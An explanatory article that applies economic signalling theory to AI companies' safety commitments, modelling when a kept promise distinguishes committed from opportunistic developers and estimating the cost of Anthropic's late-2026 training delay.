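# Which kept AI safety commitments are costly enough to separate trustworthy developers

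## Why a kept promise can tell outsiders nothing

AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about how they will build, test and release their systems. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, customers and the companies' own staff use the record of these promises to judge how a developer will behave when more is at stake. A kept promise doesn't help them judge this if a company with no interest in safety would have kept it too, for its own reasons. Economists worked out this logic in the 1970s to explain why employers care about schooling.

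### What developers promise, and to whom

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, delays or halts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Sixteen companies agreed to write such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework for six of the signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

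Developers make five kinds of promise. They promise to publish information, above all the framework itself, which California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish. They promise to test models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release and often during training. They promise to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover this, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some other developers have made no public security commitment. They promise to delay releases or development, with nine of the twelve frameworks stating conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Some also promise to refuse certain customers or uses, especially military ones. Promises to refuse have been the least stable. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That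 Killed* (Krishan, 2026), a newsletter account of an expert grading of nine companies, describes the industry as reversing its bans on military use.

Many promises to test, secure and delay are if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described these in a 2024 primer: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to talk a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

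The commitment requires little until a model comes near the tripwire. The primer counts this as an attraction, since people who think the dangerous ability is decades away can accept a commitment that they expect "to amount to little beyond running evaluations". But it is a drawback for outsiders trying to learn about the company. If no model comes near the tripwire for two years, the company will have kept its promise all that time, and outsiders will have seen only some tests. The company can also change the text in the meantime. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 onwards, and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies had backed away from some of their protocols.

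The people who interpret developers' promises face different decisions. Governments decide how much to leave to the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, while three bills before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Customers decide whose model to build on, and most of the public safety data they can consult comes from the developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Staff decide where to work and whether to stay. Rival companies and governments also watch, and Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that they want to know others are taking precautions so that they don't have to cut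 corners to keep up.

Brundage argues that these audiences should have high confidence that a developer is not planning deliberate harm, and that its statements about its tests, its safeguards and the uses of its technology are complete and accurate. He judged that the voluntary commitments leading companies made to the White House in 2023 had not met this standard, citing public distrust and policymakers' wish to go further. His evidence concerns how much audiences trusted the companies, which may differ from how much trust the companies deserved. But an audience that cannot tell developers apart can do no better than treat them alike.

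### Two kinds of developer

Suppose there are two kinds of AI developer. A committed developer places some value on safety itself, so it loses less overall by keeping a safety promise. An opportunistic developer keeps a promise only while the business benefits outweigh the costs. Those benefits include the customers, staff, investment or lighter regulation that a company gains when others believe it is committed. An opportunist can be honest and behave well. It may run excellent tests, for example, because a model that embarrasses its buyers loses sales. It behaves differently from a committed developer only once keeping a promise costs it more than it gains.

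Dividing companies into two kinds is a simplification. A company can take one danger seriously and dismiss another, and it can change when its leadership or finances change. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, an early application of signalling theory to AI developers, also questions whether a company has an "intent" to discover at all. She considers any act by which a developer conveys that its technology and methods are good for society, from publishing ethics principles to undergoing an independent audit. She points out that the people who draft a company's principles may be sincere even if the document doesn't help outsiders predict what the company will do. In her account, a bare statement of commitment works as a signal only if making such statements reliably goes together with good conduct.

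This objection does not rule out the two types if they describe conduct. The argument only requires that some companies would keep a promise despite losses that would make others break it, and that question can be asked without knowing their motives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes the same simplification for states, modeling a state in a race for powerful AI as either restrained or aggressive, with a rival that cannot tell which it is.

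### Schooling and promises

The standard treatment of the problem is Michael Spence's model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Suppose that half the applicants will produce 1 and half will produce 2. In the model, schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but the employer can see it, and less able applicants find it harder. Each unit of schooling costs a less able applicant 1 and an able applicant 0.5, counting effort and time as well as money.

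Suppose the employer now pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less able applicant would gain 1 in wages but spend 1.5 on schooling, and so does not enrol. An able applicant gains the same 1 but spends only 0.75, and so enrols. The employer is then right to believe that schooled workers are the productive ones, even though school taught them nothing. Economists call this outcome separating because the two types act differently, which lets the employer tell them apart. With these costs, any requirement between 1 and 2 units produces it.

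Suppose the employer asks for only 0.4 units instead, and pays 1 to applicants without the schooling and 1.5, the average output of the whole pool, to those with it. The less able applicant now gains 0.5 at a cost of 0.4 and enrols, as does the able applicant. In this outcome, called pooling, everybody has the diploma, so the employer learns nothing from it. Still, nobody goes without it, because anyone who did would look like a poor worker. Spence concludes that job requirements can be stable and convey no information. He shows that this can happen even when schooling costs both groups the same, in which case no level of schooling could be informative.

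In partial pooling, which lies between these outcomes, some of the weaker type imitate and others do not. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), an economics paper on what happens when AI makes imitation easier, describes how observers should respond. When everyone sends the same signal, observers should keep the assessment they already had. The fewer weak senders imitate, the more the signal should raise observers' estimate of whoever sends it.

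For AI developers, the kept promise corresponds to the diploma, and the reward for being believed corresponds to the wage. Publishing a safety framework may work much like the 0.4 units, in that a company does it because refusing would make it stand out. Spence's equal-cost case also shows that a promise can separate trustworthy developers from opportunistic ones only if it is harder for the opportunistic ones to keep. People often trust a promise because it looks hard to keep, but that is not enough if it is equally hard for both.

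A promise may fail to separate developers even when the trustworthy can keep it at lower cost. Spence considers a case in which schooling is available only in amounts of one or three units. Able applicants pay half as much per unit as the less able, but three units would still cost them 1.5 to gain 1, and one unit is cheap enough for the less able to match, so no diploma distinguishes the two groups. AI developers could face the same problem. Rosenstock observes that companies can send cheap signals without changing much of what they do, while expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. If every available promise is either trivial or ruinous, a committed developer has no way to show that it is committed.

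The AI industry differs from Spence's hiring model in two ways, and both make false confidence more likely. Spence's applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers rely on the cost of schooling instead. A few large AI developers make promises to the same audiences year after year, which gives an opportunistic developer an extra reason to keep promises that are easy to keep, because breaking one now would waste trust that could be worth more later. Spence's employers also learn after hiring which workers are productive, and they adjust their next wage offers. An AI developer's audience may get no such correction until a model is dangerous enough to make the promise hard to keep, so it can hold an untested belief for years.

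### How far a kept promise should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the developer is committed divided by the probability that it is opportunistic, so a 50% probability of commitment means odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a committed developer would perform the observed act divided by the probability that an opportunistic one would. If both are equally likely to perform the act, the ratio is 1 and observing the act doesn't change the odds.

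If committed developers keep a promise 99% of the time and opportunists keep it 95% of the time, a kept promise has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. For an outsider who starts at even odds, that raises the probability that the developer is committed from 50% to about 51%. If opportunists keep the promise only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.99/0.20, or 4.95, and the probability rises to about 83%. The developer does the same thing in both cases, but the second is stronger evidence because opportunists would usually have broken the promise. The developer's own record doesn't show what opportunists would have done.

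The table repeats the calculation for other cases, each starting from even odds and assuming that committed developers keep the promise 99% of the time. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any company.

| How often opportunists keep the promise | Probability of "committed" after it is kept | Probability of "committed" after it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (pooling) | 50% | 50% |
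| 95% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 20% | 83% | 1% |
| 0% (separating) | 100% | 1% |

In the 95% row, committed developers break an easy promise 1% of the time and opportunists break it 5% of the time. For an outsider who starts at even odds, seeing the promise kept raises confidence that the developer is committed by one percentage point, while seeing it broken lowers that confidence by 33. Breaches are also rare. The outsider should expect to see the promise kept 97% of the time, so a long clean record on easy promises is close to what anyone would have predicted.

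The factor of five depends on how rarely committed developers break the promise. If they break it 4% of the time through muddle or overwork, instead of 1%, an opportunist is only 1.25 times as likely to break it, and a breach lowers confidence that the developer is committed from 50% to only 44%. Outsiders therefore have to consider how easily a well-meaning company could have caused each breach by accident. Any company can publish a report three weeks late, but few would accidentally release a model that their own framework required them to withhold.

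The odds form also separates disagreement about how trustworthy a developer was to begin with from disagreement about how much a kept promise should change that estimate, which people often confuse. A regulator who starts at 20% and an investor who starts at 80% can agree that a promise carries a ratio of 4.95. On seeing it kept, they should move to about 55% and 95%, and they still differ because they started from different estimates. If they disagree about the ratio, they disagree about what an opportunist would have done, and evidence about costs and rewards can help settle that.

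Rosenstock doubts that promises are the best place to look for evidence. She argues that every company wants the benefit of making a commitment without the burden of following through, and that outsiders struggle to check performance on complex technical tasks, so they may learn more from what developers visibly do in the ordinary course of business. Bayes' rule applies equally well to conduct that nobody promised, so the calculation doesn't count against her view. But an explicit promise establishes in advance what counts as failure. Without that, outsiders may never recognise a breach, which is the most informative event in most rows of the table.

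Her warning about time is harder to answer. She applies Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to signals of good conduct. If regulators or large buyers begin to reward a particular promise, opportunists have a new reason to keep it. Their rate of compliance might climb from 20% towards 95%, and a promise that was good evidence when few people cared about it would become almost useless as evidence.

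## How high the cost must be before an opportunist stops imitating

The table above uses an assumed rate at which opportunists keep a promise. An outsider with rough figures for what a promise costs and what trust is worth can estimate that rate, and so decide how much weight to give a kept promise. The model below does this for a single promise. It is this reference's own illustration of standard signalling theory, and its numbers do not describe any company.

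### A model of one promise

A developer has made a public promise and must now keep it or break it. Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability, before anyone sees what the developer does, that it is committed.
- R is the reward for being believed when outsiders are certain that the developer is committed. It scales with belief, so a developer that outsiders think 60% likely to be committed receives 0.6R.
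- x is the net cost of keeping the promise, meaning what it costs the developer less any gains it would have had even if nobody had trusted it more. Estimating x for a real promise takes separate work.
- b is the value that a committed developer puts on safety itself. For an opportunist this value is zero.

Everybody knows these four amounts, but only the developer knows which type it is. A developer that breaks the promise receives no reward. Let m stand for the outsiders' belief that a developer is committed once they have seen it keep the promise. The two types then compare these amounts with the zero they would get by breaking it:

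opportunist's gain from keeping = mR − x

committed developer's gain from keeping = mR + b − x

The committed developer always gains b more, so it keeps the promise whenever an opportunist would, and sometimes when an opportunist would not.

Suppose x is at most pR. If both types keep the promise, which is called pooling, outsiders learn nothing and m stays at p. The opportunist gains pR − x, which is at least zero, so it has no reason to break the promise.

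Now let x lie between pR and R. Opportunists can't all keep the promise, because belief would stay at p and each would lose money. They can't all break it either. Outsiders would then be certain that anyone who kept it was committed, and a single opportunist could collect the full R at a cost of less than R. The outcome is stable only if some opportunists keep the promise and others break it, in a proportion that leaves each of them indifferent. Indifference requires mR = x, so belief after a kept promise is x/R. If q is the probability that an opportunist keeps the promise, Bayes' rule gives

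m = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

and setting m equal to x/R gives

q = p(R − x) / ((1 − p)x)

This is partial pooling. As x rises from pR to R, q falls from 1 to 0.

Once x passes R, an opportunist would lose money by keeping the promise, even if doing so convinced everybody. A committed developer still gains until x reaches R + b. Between R and R + b, only committed developers keep the promise, so the types separate. Above R + b, nobody keeps it.

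With p = 0.5, R = 100 and b = 30, the thresholds fall at 50, 100 and 130.

| Net cost x | Committed developer | Opportunist | Belief after the promise is kept | Committed developer's gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | keeps | keeps | 50% | 40 |
| 75 | keeps | keeps one time in three | 75% | 30 |
| 100 | keeps | breaks | 100% | 30 |
| 140 | breaks | breaks | nobody keeps it | −10 |

The easiest way to check the row for 75 is to count developers. Among 100 developers, all 50 committed ones keep the promise, and so do about 17 of the 50 opportunists. Of the 67 that keep it, 50 are committed, which is 75%, and the likelihood ratio is 3.

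At a cost of 140, a committed developer would obtain only 130 by keeping the promise, so it breaks the promise, as an opportunist would. An outsider who sees the breach should leave their estimate at 50%. At a cost of 110, a breach would have shown that the developer was an opportunist. Breaking a very costly promise can therefore be weaker evidence of opportunism than breaking a less costly one. The point where this happens depends on b, which outsiders can't observe. If b were 5 instead of 30, committed developers would give up at 105.

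A further difficulty, shown in the last column, is that a committed developer gains 40 from keeping an easy promise that proves nothing but only 30 from keeping one that proves its commitment. It would therefore rather make the easy promise and have the same reputation as the opportunists.

### Why more trust weakens the evidence

In the partial pooling range, outsiders' belief after a kept promise is x/R, which doesn't depend on their starting belief p. With R at 100, outsiders who start at 20% and outsiders who start at 50% both end at 75% when a developer keeps a promise costing 75. This is because opportunists keep the promise less often when outsiders start out more skeptical. If outsiders start at 20%, one opportunist in twelve keeps it, and the likelihood ratio is 12. If they start at 50%, one in three does, and the ratio is 3. If they start at 80%, pR is 80, which exceeds the promise's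 cost, so every opportunist keeps it and outsiders learn nothing from it.

The p in these formulas is the belief of the audience the developer wants to win over. The ratio that this belief produces also applies to an individual observer who is more sceptical than that audience. For example, if the market starts at 50%, the ratio is 3, and an observer who starts at 20% moves to about 43%.

Raising the reward has a similar effect. If R doubles to 200, pR becomes 100, and a promise that still costs 75 moves from partial to full pooling. This example quantifies Rosenstock's warning about signals that regulators or large buyers begin to reward.

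### Why expense alone does not separate the types

A commitment separates the types when its cost is between R and R + b, so the range is b wide. If R is 100 and b is 30, any cost from 100 to 130 identifies the committed developers. If b is 1, the range runs from 100 to 101, and if b is zero, no range remains, as in Spence's equal-cost case.

Economists use the term single crossing for the general form of the requirement that costs differ between types. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, a survey of the theory, explain it with a used car that is either good or a lemon. Only the seller knows which, and the seller can offer a warranty of up to four months. Suppose that repairs cost the owner of a lemon 300 a month and the owner of a good car 50, and that buyers will pay 1,000 more for a car they believe is good. A four-month warranty then costs the lemon's owner 1,200, which is more than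 the 1,000 gained by lying, and the good car's owner only 200. If the seller instead burned 900 in banknotes to prove sincerity, the cost would be the same for both types, and the owner of a lemon would still come out 100 ahead.

The single-crossing condition gets its name from a graph with the length of the warranty on one axis and the price on the other. Each curve joins combinations that a seller finds equally good. The lemon owner's curves are steeper because a lemon owner needs a larger rise in price to make up for each extra month of warranty, so a lemon owner's curve and a good owner's curve can cross only once. In other words, if one seller is willing to accept a longer warranty for a higher price, any seller with a better car strictly prefers to. Kreps and Sobel note that the condition holds in many standard examples but not everywhere, and they give lawsuits as a setting where it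 isn't a natural assumption.

Separation could fail for AI developers too. The model assumed the same cost x for both types, but a small committed company with one product may lose far more from a six-month delay than a conglomerate with other sources of income. Suppose the delay costs the small company 40 more than it costs an opportunistic conglomerate, and the small company's concern for safety is worth 30 to it. Keeping the promise is still 10 worse for the small company, so the conglomerate would keep the promise whenever the small company would. Keeping it could then never single out the committed company. Outsiders who compare developers therefore need to know what the same act costs each of them, which a large headline figure doesn't show.

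The gap between the types matters even more when the cost is uncertain. Suppose each developer knows its own exact x, but outsiders know only that x is between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely. If b is 30, committed developers keep the promise 51% of the time and opportunists 21%, so belief after a kept promise settles at about 71%. If b is 5, the rates are 15% and 10%, and belief reaches only 60%, although the average cost is still 100. As b shrinks further, the two rates converge and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

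In this example, a breach is also weaker evidence against a developer. With b at 30, committed developers break the promise about half the time, because the cost sometimes turns out to be too high even for them. Seeing the promise broken therefore lowers an outsider's confidence that the developer is committed from 50% to about 38%. In the original model, with a known cost of 110, that confidence would have fallen to zero.

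### Spending that costs both types the same

Some spending is a signal even though every company pays the same price for it. The classic case is advertising that contains no facts about the product. Bagwell and Ramey credit Phillip Nelson's papers of 1970 and 1974, and later work including Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 model, with the argument that such "dissipative" advertising can indicate quality. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as Erdem, Keane and Sun describe it in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* (2008), a company with a good product gains more from advertising because customers who try the product buy it again.

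Suppose a campaign costs 80 for each new customer it attracts, and each sale earns 60. A firm whose customers never return loses 20 on each new customer, while a firm whose customers buy twice gains 40. The campaign costs both firms the same, but it is worthwhile only for the firm that expects its customers to come back.

The same logic applies to the model of the promise. If b is zero, nobody cares about safety for its own sake. Trust might still be worth 100 to an opportunist and 130 to a developer whose systems will hold up once customers rely on them, in which case costs between 100 and 130 again separate the two. A developer that keeps its promise at such a cost expects to satisfy its customers, but it may have no other interest in safety.

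Repeat business can separate AI developers only where customers find out how the product performs. A bank that builds a service on a model will learn within months whether the model leaks account details. It won't learn whether the model's safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon work until somebody seriously tries to get past them. A developer's spending on a safety campaign or a donation to outside researchers could therefore be reasonable evidence about everyday reliability but poor evidence about rare disasters.

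Without repeat sales, the signal can even reverse. In *Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005), customers buy only once and advertising raises demand directly. The high-quality firm then raises its price and advertises less than it would if buyers could already see its quality. An outsider who assumed that the bigger spender was the better firm would be wrong in that market. So before outsiders count equal-cost spending in a developer's favour, they need a specific reason to think only a trustworthy company would earn the money back.

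### Several outcomes at the same cost

The thresholds above depend on how outsiders react to conduct they didn't expect. Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after an act they expected some developer to perform. After an act they expected from nobody, the rule would require dividing by zero, so it doesn't restrict what they believe. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, trace the large number of possible outcomes in signalling models to this freedom. If outsiders would think badly enough of anyone who departs from custom, nobody will depart from it, and their opinion is never tested. Kreps and Sobel describe this as threatening with beliefs.

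In Spence's model of hiring, any schooling requirement between 1 and 2 units separated able applicants from less able ones. If employers insist on 1.7 units and treat everyone with less as unproductive, able applicants will get 1.7 units, although 1.1 would be enough to deter less able applicants from imitating them. Nobody gets 1.1 units, so the employers never discover that their belief about such people is wrong.

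Cho and Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, for discarding outcomes that rest on beliefs of this kind. *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, reduces it to two conditions. An outcome fails if some type would gain from an unexpected act if observers recognised its type, and if no other type could gain from the same act even if observers held the most favourable beliefs about it. Observers then have no good reason to attribute the act to any other type.

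An able applicant who stops at 1.1 units meets both conditions. The applicant saves 0.6 units of schooling, while a less able applicant who did the same would net at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, less than the 1 available without schooling. The requirement of 1.7 units therefore fails, and only the lowest separating requirement, 1 unit, remains.

The test also rules out the pooling outcome in which everybody obtains 0.4 units and earns 1.5. A less able applicant nets 1.1 there, so wouldn't take more than 0.9 units even for the top wage of 2. An able applicant nets 1.3 and would take up to 1.4 units for that wage. Employers should therefore conclude that anyone with 1.2 units is able and pay them 2, which gives able applicants a reason to leave the pooling outcome.

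Whether AI developers can take a similar step depends on how much the committed ones value it. In the earlier example, both types keep a promise that costs 40, and the opportunist gains 10 from it while the committed developer gains 40. Suppose there is a stricter version that nobody has tried yet. The opportunist wouldn't keep it at any cost above 90, because full belief is worth only 100 and it already gains 10 from the old promise. If the committed developer values the stricter version at 30, the same as the old one, its limit is also 90, and both types stay with the old promise. If it values the extra safety and puts the stricter version at 45, its limit rises to 105, so a cost between 90 and 105 would let it separate itself from the opportunist. A committed developer can therefore separate itself only if the stricter promise also provides more of the safety it cares about, because extra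 cost alone falls equally on both types.

An outcome in which every developer breaks the promise can also be stable. In the model so far, a developer receives nothing after a breach. But if every developer breaks the promise, outsiders learn nothing from a breach and may trust each developer as much as before, which is worth 50 in the example. At a cost of 70, the test rules this outcome out. An opportunist that unexpectedly kept the promise would end up with at most 30, less than the 50 it already has, while a committed developer could end up with 60, so outsiders should conclude that any developer that keeps the promise is committed. At a cost of 110, a committed developer that kept the promise would end up with only 20 even if everyone trusted it, so it has no reason to try. Yet the original outcome, in which committed developers keep the promise and outsiders punish breaches, is also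 stable at 110. Developers with the same values and costs might keep the promise in one industry and break it in another because outsiders in the second have come to treat breaches as normal.

In *Signaling Games*, a set of MIT lectures, Wolitzky (2024) compares the test to an unspoken speech in which the sender explains that only one type would have a reason to act this way. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that if people can make such speeches, the model should include both the speeches and what listeners infer from them. Kreps and Sobel report another objection, that the test measures each departure against what the types earn in the existing outcome, but nobody can count on those earnings if that outcome is suspect.

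For AI developers, the number of types is probably a more serious problem. Wolitzky shows that in Spence's model the test selects the least costly separating outcome only if there are two types. With three, a middling applicant who tries to stand out can't rely on employers to rule out the least able type, who might gain by passing for the best. A stricter test called D1 restores the result for any number of types by attributing an unexpected act to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of responses. Real developers range from indifferent to devoted about safety, with many in between, so the two-type version of the argument overstates how easily a committed company could set itself apart.

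None of these tests covers how companies and audiences arrive at an outcome. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tried four learning algorithms on small games with two types, two signals and two responses. In a game modelled on Spence's, with one pooling and one separating outcome, the algorithms reliably settled, but which outcome they reached depended on where they started. In another game, one type always sends the same signal and the other randomises, as opportunists do at a cost of 75. Three of the four algorithms never settled in 50 runs from either kind of starting point, and the fourth always did. The games were tiny and companies are not learning algorithms, but the result is a reason to trust the model's thresholds more than its exact prediction that one opportunist in three will keep the promise.

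### Why good intentions are harder to signal than resolve

States face a problem similar to the developer's when they try to convince rivals that they are peaceful. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares this with convincing a rival that one is willing to fight. In both cases, a signal's credibility depends on its net cost to a dishonest sender, and it need not have a net cost for an honest one. Yoder argues that honest states can often show they are willing to fight at no cost, while the best-known signals of peaceful intent are costly even for honest states.

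A leader who publicly threatens to defend a disputed territory and then backs down will look weak or incompetent to voters. The threat is therefore a serious risk for a bluffing state, but no risk for a state that really intends to fight, because it will never have to back down. Resolved states make the strongest threat they can, so rivals read a mild one as weakness. Military spending works in a similar way. Extra troops cost money for any state, but they benefit only a state that would fight if challenged.

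Signals of peaceful intent offer few such bargains. Yoder reviews the signals scholars have proposed, including cutting armed forces, passing up easy expansion, and buying defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient. Each can leave a peaceful state more exposed, often to a third country outside the exchange. An arms control treaty reassures the other side only if it favours that side, since a hostile state might also sign a treaty that improved its own relative position. When defensive weapons are both efficient and easy to tell apart from offensive ones, a peaceful state can specialise in them without giving anything up, but many hostile states would do the same, so the choice reveals little.

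In the model, a resolved state usually has a b at least as large as the cost x, so it will send the signal whatever others believe. A peaceful state has a b smaller than x, so it sends the signal only for the reward R, and stops when the cost exceeds R + b. Dishonest states benefit from this reluctance, because they only have to match the weak signals that honest states are willing to send.

AI safety promises are a form of reassurance, and those that require delay closely resemble disarmament. A developer that holds back a model loses ground to rivals that promised nothing, much as a state that disarms becomes more vulnerable to third countries. If every rival made and kept the same promise, a committed developer would lose less ground by keeping it. So would an opportunist, which means a kept promise would be weaker evidence of which kind of developer had made it.

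Yoder finds two further differences between the tasks. The first is that a growing power willing to fight today will be at least as willing when it is stronger, so its threats remain informative, whereas one that cooperates today may only be waiting. In the early 2000s American observers knew that even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate, since cooperation kept its economy growing and avoided containment. The second is that a state that wants concessions has an interest in revealing what it cares about most, while a state trying to look harmless prefers to keep its motives vague. In the 1960s the United States made its commitment to Berlin more believable by acknowledging that it might back down over Czechoslovakia. China can keep its motives vague by attributing its claims in the South China Sea to national identity rather than to control of shipping. Similarly, outsiders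 cannot easily tell whether a developer turned down a contract out of caution or because the work was unprofitable.

The comparison is limited evidence about companies. Yoder surveyed the signals that scholars have discussed but did not count how often states use each kind, which the article calls "ultimately an empirical question". States and companies may also face different penalties for breaking a promise. Yoder says voters seldom punish a leader for reversing a concession to a rival, and some experiments have found no such penalty. Allies might punish a broken assurance, but only if the state needs them and they can credibly leave. Some of an AI developer's staff and large customers are both needed and able to leave, so they have leverage over its promises that voters rarely have over a leader's assurances to other states.

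Yoder also describes how the audience can lower the cost needed to separate the two types. A state facing a rising power can practise limited containment whatever the other side does, so a hostile power gains less by pretending to be friendly. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum level of oversight for every developer, however good its record. If that reduced the reward for being believed from 100 to 70, an opportunist would stop keeping the promise that costs 75, while a committed developer, which would bear costs up to 100, would still keep it.

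## Measuring what a kept commitment really cost the developer

In the model above, everybody knew the net cost x. Outsiders who judge a real promise have to estimate it, mostly from the developer's own statements and accounts. The estimate takes four steps:

1. State what the developer would have done without the promise. Every later figure is a difference from this baseline.
2. Add up what the developer lost compared with the baseline: sales, its lead over rivals, and the staff and computing power that would have done other work.
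3. Subtract the gains that come whether or not anyone trusts the developer more, such as lawsuits avoided, a better product or relief from a shortage of computing power.
4. List separately what the developer gained because people believed it. This is the reward R, and it belongs on the other side of the comparison.

Whether a gain belongs in step 3 or step 4 depends on whether the developer would still have received it after keeping the promise in secret. Fixing a security hole protects a company even if nobody hears about it, but a recruit drawn by the company's reputation for caution would not have come if the promise had been kept in secret. Some gains belong partly in each step, as when a bank buys a model both because the model works reliably and because the bank trusts its developer.

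An outsider who subtracts the reward from the cost and then compares the result with the reward counts the reward twice. Suppose R is 100 and b is 30, as before, and keeping the promise has a net cost of 120 before the reward. An opportunist would lose 20 by keeping the promise even if everyone believed it, so it breaks the promise, while a committed developer gains 10 and keeps it. The outsider subtracts 100 from 120, compares the remaining 20 with the reward of 100, and wrongly concludes that any opportunist would have kept the promise too.

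### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a federal AI law and listed steps Anthropic had taken towards them without waiting for one.

The step that made the headlines was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the company wanted at least six more weeks to tighten security and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

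Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

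Anthropic had already told investors about the training delay. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, it said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The filing was 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but the delay still led the story in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a danger, warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The October and November statements almost certainly describe the same delay.

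On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. If the delay caused the whole rise, it would be one of the most profitable safety measures any company has adopted.

### What Anthropic would otherwise have done

Anthropic's stated baseline is a training run that starts in November. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who uses Claude, points out that nobody outside the company saw that schedule. The baseline therefore depends on Anthropic's own account.

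The essay and the delay need different baselines. By 30 November Anthropic had already decided to wait and had told its investors, so publishing the essay cost it little. The costs come from the waiting itself, the held releases and the staff moves. The 14-day rule had cost almost nothing by then, because it costs Anthropic something only when the company has a new leading model and keeps it out of capabilities research for two weeks.

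It is harder to say what an opportunist would have done in Anthropic's place. In October, Anthropic told investors the reason for the delay was protection against theft, which matters to any company whose main asset is a file that can be copied. In November, it added alignment as a reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances that aren't obvious. If Anthropic would have had to wait until January anyway, then the baseline is January and the delay had no cost.

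### Lost sales

Anthropic's published revenue allows a rough estimate of what six weeks might cost if the November baseline is right. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the third quarter at about $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which averages about $1.3 billion a week.

Six weeks of sales at that rate would be $7.8 billion, but Anthropic did not lose this, because it went on selling its existing models. What it lost is the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in during those weeks:

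lost revenue = weeks of delay × weekly revenue at launch × extra share of sales from the new model

| Case | Weeks of delay | Weekly revenue at launch | Extra sales from the new model | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | $1.3 billion | 5% | $0.4 billion |
| Middle | 6 | $1.3 billion | 20% | $1.6 billion |
| High | 6 | $2.6 billion | 45% | $7.0 billion |

The percentages are assumptions. In the low case, most customers would have been nearly as happy with Anthropic's other releases. In the high case, the new model brings as much growth as the whole company had in the third quarter, and revenue doubles before launch, which would take a little under six months at that pace. In all three cases, the launch slips by the full six weeks. If every later model is also six weeks late, Anthropic will lose a similar amount each time. If it extends the delay beyond January, the losses grow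 in proportion.

Lost revenue is also more than lost profit, by an amount that depends on how much the developer's costs fall with its sales. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, so if its costs fell in step with its sales, losing $1.6 billion of revenue would reduce its profit by less than $0.2 billion. But a developer can't cancel its data centres for six weeks. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. With fixed costs like these, the lost profit in the middle case could be close to the full $1.6 billion.

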